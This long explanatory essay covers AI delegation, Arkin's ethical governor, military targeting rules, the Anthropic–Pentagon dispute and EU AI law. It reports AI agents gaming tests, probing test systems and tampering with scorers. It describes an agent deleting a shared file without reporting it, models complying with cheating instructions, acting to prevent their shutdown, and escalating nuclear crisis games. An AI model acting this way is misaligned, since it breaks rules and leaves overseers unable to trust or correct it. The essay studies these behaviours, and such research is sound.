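People and machines differed far more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions for the die-roll task and gave the same kind of instructions to language models. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

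All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the result shows a danger that people debating drones hardly discussed. An order to do something wrong usually has to pass through other people, and some of them refuse. Replacing those people with software removes a check, even if the person giving the order is no worse than before. Delegating also becomes easier, so people may do it more often and total dishonesty may rise.

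*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. Everyone in that game gains if the group succeeds, whereas in the die-roll task people can earn more only by cheating. The effect of delegation may therefore depend largely on what the task rewards.

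The critics' claim therefore applies to agents in a modified form. The original claim concerned people who could see exactly what they were doing but acted from far away and in safety. With agents, the danger is greater when people can ask for a result without saying how to get it, and when nobody in between will refuse. The remedy also differs. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret them, and always leaving people the option of doing the task themselves. About 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

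### Arkin's better soldier

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, started from the poor record of human soldiers, who have killed civilians and prisoners out of fear, anger or vengefulness. A robot has no such emotions, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. In a column on the Peace Economy Project's website, Arkin recalls friends who served in Vietnam and fired at "anything that moved" in free-fire zones, and suggests that machines could do better. Arkin didn't expect perfection, according to lecture slides from Tufts University. The aim was a robot that would "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity", as the publisher Routledge puts it in describing Arkin's book.

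A lack of anger doesn't make a machine lawful, so Arkin also needed a way to make it follow rules. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) describes the method. Arkin first defined the set of all actions by which a robot could kill, and then a set of constraints on them based on the laws of war. A separate component, the ethical governor, applies the constraints. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype. It works like this:

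1. The robot's control system interprets what the sensors detect and proposes a response, such as firing at a vehicle.
2. If the response is lethal, the governor checks it against the coded constraints before the robot acts.
3. If the response breaks none of them, it belongs to the set of permitted lethal responses, and the robot may carry it out.
4. If it breaks any of them, the governor replaces it with the "null response", so the robot doesn't fire.
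5. The governor then notifies the planning system, which can look for another way to do the job, and warns the operator which constraints the action might have broken.

Suppose the constraints forbid firing within 500 metres of a hospital, and the robot proposes to hit a truck 300 metres from one. The governor blocks the shot, however valuable the truck is. The governor can't propose targets, so adding it can only reduce the number of shots.

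The governor was one part of a larger design. The abstract on FoAM's *robot ethics* page also lists constraints built into the robot's ordinary behaviour, advice to operators about their responsibility, and "affective functions" that adapt the robot after it has acted unethically. These are signals that play the role of an emotion, in this case something like guilt. Arkin evidently thought a robot should lack some human emotions but have substitutes for others.

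### Can anyone write the constraints?

The main objection is that the laws of war require judgment that nobody can write down as a list of constraints. The distance to a hospital is easy to code, but surrender is much harder because people surrender in many ways and some only pretend to. In its 2012 report calling for a ban, Human Rights Watch imagined a mother running towards two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third person charging.

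The rule of proportionality is even harder to program. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the value of destroying a bridge may depend on what the enemy plans to do next week. Route Fifty notes that even people find many choices in combat ethically murky. This slightly supports Arkin's argument, because he compares robots with real soldiers rather than with a perfect judge, but it doesn't explain how to program a decision that experts dispute.

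A robot that held its fire in every doubtful case, as Arkin could propose in reply, would be safe but much less useful, and its owners would have a strong reason to loosen the constraints. The governor also depends on information from the rest of the system. In 2003 the Patriot's software classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and a governor working from that classification would have allowed it to fire.

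Language model agents already have something like a governor in the permissions that their surrounding programs enforce. Automated checks play a similar role, and the one in Claude Code uses a second model instead of coded constraints. But doing nothing is a less reliable default for agents than for weapons. A weapon that doesn't fire usually does no harm, while an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

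### How often do agents cheat?

Researchers can test Arkin's claim on language model agents by measuring how the agents behave when they have an incentive to break the rules. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, or cheating on ordinary tasks, that covers 20 models and 25 scenarios.

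*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one form of cheating. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the work.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
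|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. Neither the uncertainty nor the possible conflict could explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

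That gap is a serious difficulty for Arkin's argument. All of these models lack a body, fear and anger, yet one cheats almost 80 times as often as another, and rates differ widely even between models from the same company. Lacking those things therefore isn't enough to produce good conduct. The low rates also show that developers can build agents that seldom cheat in these tests. But the tracker compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether an agent would behave better than a human employee given the same task.

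### Human text without human feelings

Arkin assumed that engineers would build a robot's behaviour from parts they understood, and that the robot would have no human motives unless somebody added them. A language model instead learns from human writing, which describes panic, revenge, flattery and fraud as well as patience and fairness. A model that can predict what a frightened official would write can also produce it, whether or not it feels anything. In some experiments, models that came across plans to replace them or shut them down acted to prevent it, so a machine can behave as if it wanted to preserve itself even though nobody gave it that goal.

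Human text is probably not the main cause of cheating. Developers also train models on tasks that a program scores, and if a shortcut earns a good score, training makes the shortcut more likely. Faisal reports research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Training of this kind would help explain why models that learned from similar text differ so much in Gray Swan's tests.

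Agents are also open to something that looks like peer pressure. Olsthoorn suggests that drone pilots, far from the battlefield, may feel less peer pressure than other soldiers do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

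In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This could have happened without the agents feeling any pressure, because a teammate's solution becomes part of the text that a model continues, and an example in that text can affect the model more than a label of disapproval does. Either way, the result is much the same for the person who relies on a team of agents.

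The same training also lets a language model follow a rule that nobody has translated into code, which Arkin's robots could not do. An employer can write "don't delete anything another team is using", and the agent can look for signs of use that the employer never listed. This partly answers the objection that judgment can't be coded. A system that has learned from many descriptions of frightened parents would find the mother with the two children easier to interpret, if its sensors captured the scene accurately.

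How well agents obey such rules depends on the wording and the model. Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the dishonest instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. But this is also the least practical kind of rule, because somebody has to foresee the particular form of cheating.

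Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar pattern in 22 newer models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when they had no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5% when they were given a list of forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more under some of the instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

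An employer also cannot rely on agents to report their own violations. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

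Arkin's idea of a separate veto is therefore more useful for agents than the argument about emotions. Written rules can cover cases that no programmer foresaw, but a model may not follow them or may copy a teammate's bad example, so agents also need hard limits. In the shared storage case, a written rule could tell the agent to check with the other teams first, and the storage system could block the deletion of any file that a team had opened that week.

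## Which rules apply when a language model helps to choose military targets?

The law of war applies to an officer who chooses targets, with or without a language model's help. But most of the rules that governments have written or discussed for autonomous weapons cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A model that sorts intelligence and recommends targets is a decision-support system, because a person formally decides what to attack. It can therefore fall outside those rules even when its recommendations largely determine the decision.

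### What the American directive covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, even if an operator can stop it, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous, even if nobody can recall them after launch.

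With either kind, commanders and operators must be able to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the 2012 version already required. The US government explained in 2018 that what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Nobody has to control the weapon by hand, because a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and why to use it.

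Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Department of Defense allows some exceptions, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

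The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Software that merges radar tracks and ranks targets for an officer is arguably not a weapon. If such software sends a target's coordinates straight to a missile, which then launches, the two together select and attack a target without human action, so they should need senior approval. If an officer instead looks at the software's recommendation for ten seconds and accepts it, a human has formally selected the target. The missile then counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need that approval, even if the officer checked nothing.

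On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a gap because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

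Congress and the Pentagon are also acting on autonomous weapons more broadly. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on proposed legislation. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn and that, two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for organising it.

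### Which truck has the hostage?

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that language model agents can make human judgment ineffective well before anyone decides to fire. Davidovic focuses on data fusion, which combines radar, video, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture of the battlefield.

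Older software needs its goals and rules in advance. If a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures it at 38, the software may show two vehicles unless an engineer has written a rule for reconciling those two sensors. A language model could work out from the context that both sensors are tracking the same truck. It could also take a new goal during an operation. In Davidovic's example, a commander says one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks the agent to find out which.

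Davidovic names four features that make agents good at this work, each of which also moves a decision away from people. In the hostage search, they might work as follows.

| Feature | What the agent does | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends a drone for a closer look without asking | When the evidence is sufficient, and when to consult someone |
| Interpretation | Treats a patch of blue on three cameras as the hostage's clothing | What ambiguous evidence means |
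| Pursuit of goals | Splits the order into smaller tasks and changes their priority | What the order requires in practice |
| Memory | Distrusts a camera that failed before in similar shade | Which past events are relevant |

The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Governments want human judgment in the kill chain for reasons such as safety and responsibility.
2. For it to serve those purposes, someone's judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another.
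3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine which target that is.
4. If agents do this work, the important judgments in it are no longer human.
5. So a person who only approves the strike does not supply the judgment that governments want.

Davidovic compares the military officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a murder suspect owns the right kind of gun and that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor formally decides to charge an innocent person, but the police officer's selection of evidence explains that decision.

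People could also exercise judgment when they test an agent before an army uses it, or by monitoring it during an operation. Davidovic replies that an agent which keeps revising its plan may end up too far from what its developers or commanders intended. Nobody could follow all its steps in real time either, so the people monitoring it would need AI of their own. They would then be judging whether the monitoring software worked rather than whether a truck is a lawful target.

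How soon this matters depends partly on what armies buy. Davidovic models such a system on Lattice, a battle-management product from the defence company Anduril, though there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It also announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

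### Could the officer read the whole file?

The prosecutor example suggests the best reply to Davidovic. The prosecutor made a mistake because the video was missing, and would probably have found it if given the whole police file and time to read it. An army could require an agent to keep the original images and messages, list what it discarded, and present the evidence against its recommendation. An analyst in the hostage search could then open the three pictures and see that the blue patch is a tarpaulin. If that stops the raid, the analyst's judgment has changed the outcome, so it belongs in any explanation of that outcome.

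Commanders have also always relied on staff who choose what to show them. Davidovic could answer that the staff are people, so their choices are still human judgments. But software was making some of these choices long before language models. In 2003 the Patriot system classified a British jet as a missile before the Patriot's crew decided anything, and that classification explains the deaths better than the crew's decision does. This supports Davidovic's concern about the earlier steps, but it also shows that the problem isn't unique to language models. Language models extend the problem to many more kinds of evidence, and they can choose what evidence to collect next.

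Whether the reply works depends mainly on how much time people have to check each recommendation. Suppose eight analysts each spend ten hours a day checking. If the agent produces 200 recommendations a day, they can spend 24 minutes on each. At 2,000 a day, they have less than two and a half minutes, which is hardly enough to open the original files. Anduril advertises Lattice as working at speeds "beyond human capacity", and an army that buys software for that reason will be reluctant to slow it down. People can therefore still exercise judgment in a single hostage search, but Davidovic is probably right about mass targeting.

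### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over language models and war in 2026 was about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the next events from a court opinion:

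- On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. That worry has some technical basis, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can interrupt it. But a contract that rules out two uses does not give the company a hidden way to turn the model off. The Pentagon could also have bought from a different company without declaring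 Anthropic a security risk.

Horowitz, now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the quarrel was needless. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons. But as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to build such weapons with language models. He doubted that such a weapon would pass the department's own review, partly because it is hard to know how to test a language model for a use where mistakes kill people. He also criticised Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows exactly what it covers.

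Horowitz added a practical reason why language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, because an enemy may jam it. A model that runs only in a company's data centre can't guide such a weapon, but it can help to plan an operation. The rules on autonomous weapons are therefore least likely to cover the work that suits these models best. Anthropic's two prohibitions, as the court described them, don't clearly cover that work either, because an officer who accepts a recommended target is not waging autonomous warfare.

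The courts have split over the Pentagon's response, in which Hegseth issued designations against Anthropic under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could endanger important operations.

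On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

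### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Horowitz worries more about senior leaders who trust AI too much than about drone swarms. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System already collects information about enemy forces on a dashboard for commanders, and he expects the recommendations from such systems to become more specific. Automation bias could affect a general as easily as a programmer. Soldiers have training and standard procedures for their weapons, but the leaders above them may have neither for AI systems.

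In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published an experiment on how language models handle decisions at that level. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

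At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Attacks on the scale of a full nuclear war were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

The 95% comes from games designed as nuclear crises, in which nobody could die and there were no human players for comparison, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. The models also played the leaders themselves, whereas a decision-support system advises a leader. A more useful result is that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when it faced one. An army that tested it only in exercises without deadlines could have badly misjudged the advice it would give in a real crisis, when leaders are most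 likely to want a quick answer.

### What the UN conference decided

The UN talks on autonomous weapons reached their deadline in November. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, and a clear majority at its review conference in Geneva supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted the protocol within a year. According to the legal news service JURIST, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

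The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

Løvold describes how the majority gave way during the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, those words had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" because Russia objected.

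The final mandate, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss have a point, because the experts now have a task and a deadline, but Russia or the United States can still prevent the text from becoming law.

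### Did the focus on firing leave a gap?

Even the protocol that most states wanted might not have covered a model that recommends targets. The UN's guidance defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, and that definition doesn't cover strikes that an officer approves. Negotiators could have chosen a wider definition, but they already had trouble agreeing on the narrow one.

Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm, whatever software they use to support their decisions. Horowitz thinks these duties and the Pentagon's guidance on the use of force matter more than Directive 3000.09 for keeping people involved in decisions. When Schneider asked what would happen if leaders ignored the law, Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

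The law of war doesn't specify how many recommendations one officer may approve in an hour, or whether the officer must see the evidence the software left out. REAIM, a series of international meetings on military AI, has produced non-binding guidance that covers systems from design to use and identifies the erosion of human judgment as a key concern.

The older debate recognised that human approval can be empty. Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that someone who presses a button because a computer suggests it isn't really in control. In the summer of 2025, *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warned that agents might influence or make battlefield decisions and need people only for "a final approval". Its author had followed the UN talks since 2015 and thought they had struggled to keep pace with the technology. The definitions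 that came out of the older debate still depend on whether a person makes the final selection, because that is easier to write into a rule than the quality of the person's judgment.

Davidovic thinks a ban on agents in data fusion is unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting them. Davidovic instead recommends that armed forces develop better tests, including tests of people and agents working together. They should also build in limits that no language model interprets, and decide how far human judgment may be from the outcome. Davidovic warns that insisting on a human signature can distract governments from these measures.

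The officer's signature still has some value because it identifies someone who must answer for the strike. But that officer would be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over, unless the army also provides the evidence and time needed to refuse. A revised Directive 3000.09 could require both and extend senior review to any software that selects which targets an officer sees.

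## How did the picture of a robot shape European AI law?

European lawmakers began their work on civilian AI by thinking about robots. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed several rules that made sense mainly for machines with bodies, and none of them became law. Language models posed a different problem for the EU's AI Act of 2024, because its first draft classified each system by the purpose its maker intended, as EU law already did for toys and medical devices.

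### What Parliament asked for in 2017

On 16 February 2017, members of the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robots and civil liability. They wanted the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation. The Commission could refuse but had to give its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*.

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on the subject two years earlier, with Mady Delvaux, a politician from Luxembourg, as its chair. While the text was still a draft, Weng (2016) interviewed her for *A European perspective on robot law*. Delvaux had relied heavily on RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project, and wanted to deal with self-driving cars and drones first. The group left out military robots. The AI Act later excluded military systems too, so it doesn't cover software that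 recommends targets to an army.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. Kaja Kallas, then an Estonian member, tried to have that passage deleted, as Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows, but it stayed in. Parliament then asked the Commission to define a "smart robot" by these characteristics:

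- It gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings.
- It has "at least a minor physical support".
- It adapts its behaviour to its surroundings.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.
- It learns from experience, though Parliament made this one optional.

A language model agent meets every compulsory condition except the one requiring at least a minor physical support. If the server it runs on counted as that support, the condition would exclude no software, because all software runs on a computer. In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux asked how one definition could cover a vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car and an algorithm, and left the answer to the Commission.

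The definition mattered because Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots. *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a summary for Parliament's research service, describes it as a register of smart robots with a physical support. One option was to give each robot a number linking it to a compensation fund, so that anyone it injured could find out who would pay.

Registering each machine would suit a delivery robot that spends years on the same streets, but it suits agents badly because a company can start a thousand copies of one and shut them all down the same day. Parliament was right that victims need a way to trace somebody, as the anonymous agents on Moltbook have since shown, but a lasting identifier for whoever runs the agents would be more useful. The AI Act provides for a public database of certain high-risk systems, which lists each kind of system rather than each copy.

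### Good predictions about the wrong machines

Parliament's most accurate prediction was about machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms, conclude contracts and decide how to carry them out. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) reports that AI agents now negotiate contracts commercially. Such agents need no body, so Parliament's definition of a smart robot would probably have excluded them. Parliament also went too far when it concluded that these machines make the traditional rules of contract inapplicable. Lawyers have found that ideas such as apparent authority still help, even if they don't settle every case.

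The resolution also warned that children, old people and people with disabilities might become emotionally attached to robots. The members who passed it were thinking of machines that care for people at home. But *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the American case about a 14-year-old's suicide, concerns a chatbot app.

Some of the best ideas were in a voluntary code for robotics engineers and a model licence for designers, both annexed to the resolution. Under the code, control required reversibility, the ability to undo the last action or series of actions. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway had not yet extended this protection to deletions made by programs. Under the licence, designers were to make a robot's decisions traceable and ensure that people could recognise it as a robot. The AI Act contains a similar duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

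Parliament held that the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction must bind the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. Parliament's reason is now weaker, because a deployer can type that law into an agent's standing instructions in plain English, and the agent will take some account of it. But agents don't follow such general rules reliably, so Parliament was still right to place the duties on people.

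Parliament's forecast about employment was less accurate. It expected lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors to be more exposed to automation, but language models have been most useful for office work and programming.

### The idea of an electronic person

Parliament argued that ordinary liability rules would not suffice once a robot makes autonomous decisions, because no one could be identified under them as having to pay. This is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. A draft from May 2016, quoted in Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), had given them "specific rights and obligations". The final text mentioned only the responsibility,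 and added that for the time being a human must be responsible.

Delvaux compared legal personality for robots to that of companies. A company can own money, owe money and be sued separately from its shareholders. Similarly, a robot that helps people at home could have its own fund, and anyone it injured could claim from the fund even if nobody else was liable. In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri finds that the proposal contains both this practical model and rhetoric that treats robots as human.

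Suppose the robot has €200,000 in its fund and causes an injury that costs €1 million. If only the robot is liable, the victim loses €800,000 and the manufacturer pays nothing beyond its contribution to the fund. If the manufacturer remains liable for the rest, the victim can recover everything, but the robot's legal status adds nothing that compulsory insurance couldn't provide. Parliament had already listed compulsory insurance and compensation funds as separate options.

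In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, identifies the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans as the driving force behind the letter. By June it had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author was one of them. They made several arguments:

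- Parliament had overestimated real robots. Its view of them was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements", as Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes the letter.
- If lawmakers modelled the robot's status on that of a human being, robots would acquire rights that conflict with human rights.
- If they modelled it on that of a company, there would still have to be people behind the robot to represent and direct it.

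Nevejans added that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey, who also signed, called the proposal a "slimy" way for manufacturers to avoid responsibility.

The argument about human rights is the weakest, because companies have legal personality without the right to marry or vote. Delvaux replied that Parliament never meant to give robots human rights, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. Nevejans's argument is much stronger, as the €800,000 shortfall shows.

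Sharkey's suspicion about motives fits only part of the industry. Delcker reports that some manufacturers supported electronic personhood, but two industry associations opposed it. The head of robotics at VDMA, which represents German engineering companies, thought it might happen in 50 years but not in ten. *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy* (Heney, 2017) reports that EUnited Robotics, a European trade body, expected that people or companies could always be held accountable for a robot for the next ten to fifteen years. The group also objected to the cost of the register and of compulsory insurance, and asked people to stop using the word "robot" for software.

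### What became of it

In 2019 the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. According to CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* (2019), the group reasoned that existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm these systems cause.

One of the group's examples is a surgical robot that injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital took every possible care. The hospital would have to pay if a human surgeon it employed had made a comparable mistake, so the group thought it would be inconsistent to deny compensation to the robot's patient. Making the hospital pay would fill the gap that worried Parliament without creating a new kind of legal person.

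Parliament's complaint about existing rules was partly right, and the group agreed that they needed some changes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the German ruling against Google have since shown that ordinary law can apply to a company whose system makes false statements, although harder cases remain.

*The expert groups report on liability for artificial intelligence* criticised the expert group's "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". A fund attached to the machine would probably not help when nobody can trace an agent's owner, because an owner who hides from the law is unlikely to have paid into it. In October 2020 Parliament itself abandoned the idea of electronic personhood and asked for a liability law based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

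Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to Ning and Ding. Both writers nevertheless want to revive a limited form of legal personhood for the most advanced systems. Their proposal explicitly covers AI agents, but it still reflects the picture of a robot, because a system would qualify only if it was deeply engaged with the physical world as well as with data, people and long-term goals of its own. An agent that ran a bank would not qualify without a body, though it could ruin far more people than a household robot could.

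### A law organised by purpose

EU product-safety law usually starts from what a product is for. The manufacturer states the intended use, checks the product against the requirements for products of that kind, and marks it as compliant before selling it. A toy maker must make sure a small child can't choke on the parts, but doesn't have to test whether the toy can support a car.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* extended this method to AI in April 2021. It would ban a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including documentation, good data and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement would be to tell people they were dealing with AI. Most systems would face no new requirements. If the AI was a safety component of a machine, a medical device or a toy,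 assessors would check that it met the new requirements as part of the existing procedure for that product. The high-risk list also included software without a body, such as programs that sort job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan.

This works well for a program with one function. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what the software is for, can test it on past applications and can describe its limits to employers.

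A language model that can rank job applicants, write poems and fix a calendar app has no single purpose to test. If only the stated purpose counted, a developer could avoid the high-risk requirements by calling the model a general assistant. Counting every possible use would force the developer to test it for hiring, lending, marking exams and everything else on the high-risk list, even if no customer wanted those uses. The 2021 proposal also transferred the duties to any company that gave a system a new, high-risk purpose, so a ten-person recruitment firm that built its service on somebody else's model would have had to document training data it had never seen.

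### How lawmakers added general-purpose models

National governments and Parliament, which both had to approve the law, tried several ways of dealing with this problem. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the governments' talks, suggested leaving general-purpose systems out unless someone gave them a purpose that the law covered. In December 2022 the governments agreed instead that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose, and left the details to the Commission.

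OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before that agreement, and by June 2023 Parliament wanted separate rules for the models themselves, whatever people used them for. France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. In December 2023, negotiators settled on binding rules for models, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

The final Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model's developer must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material, with some exceptions for free and open models. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

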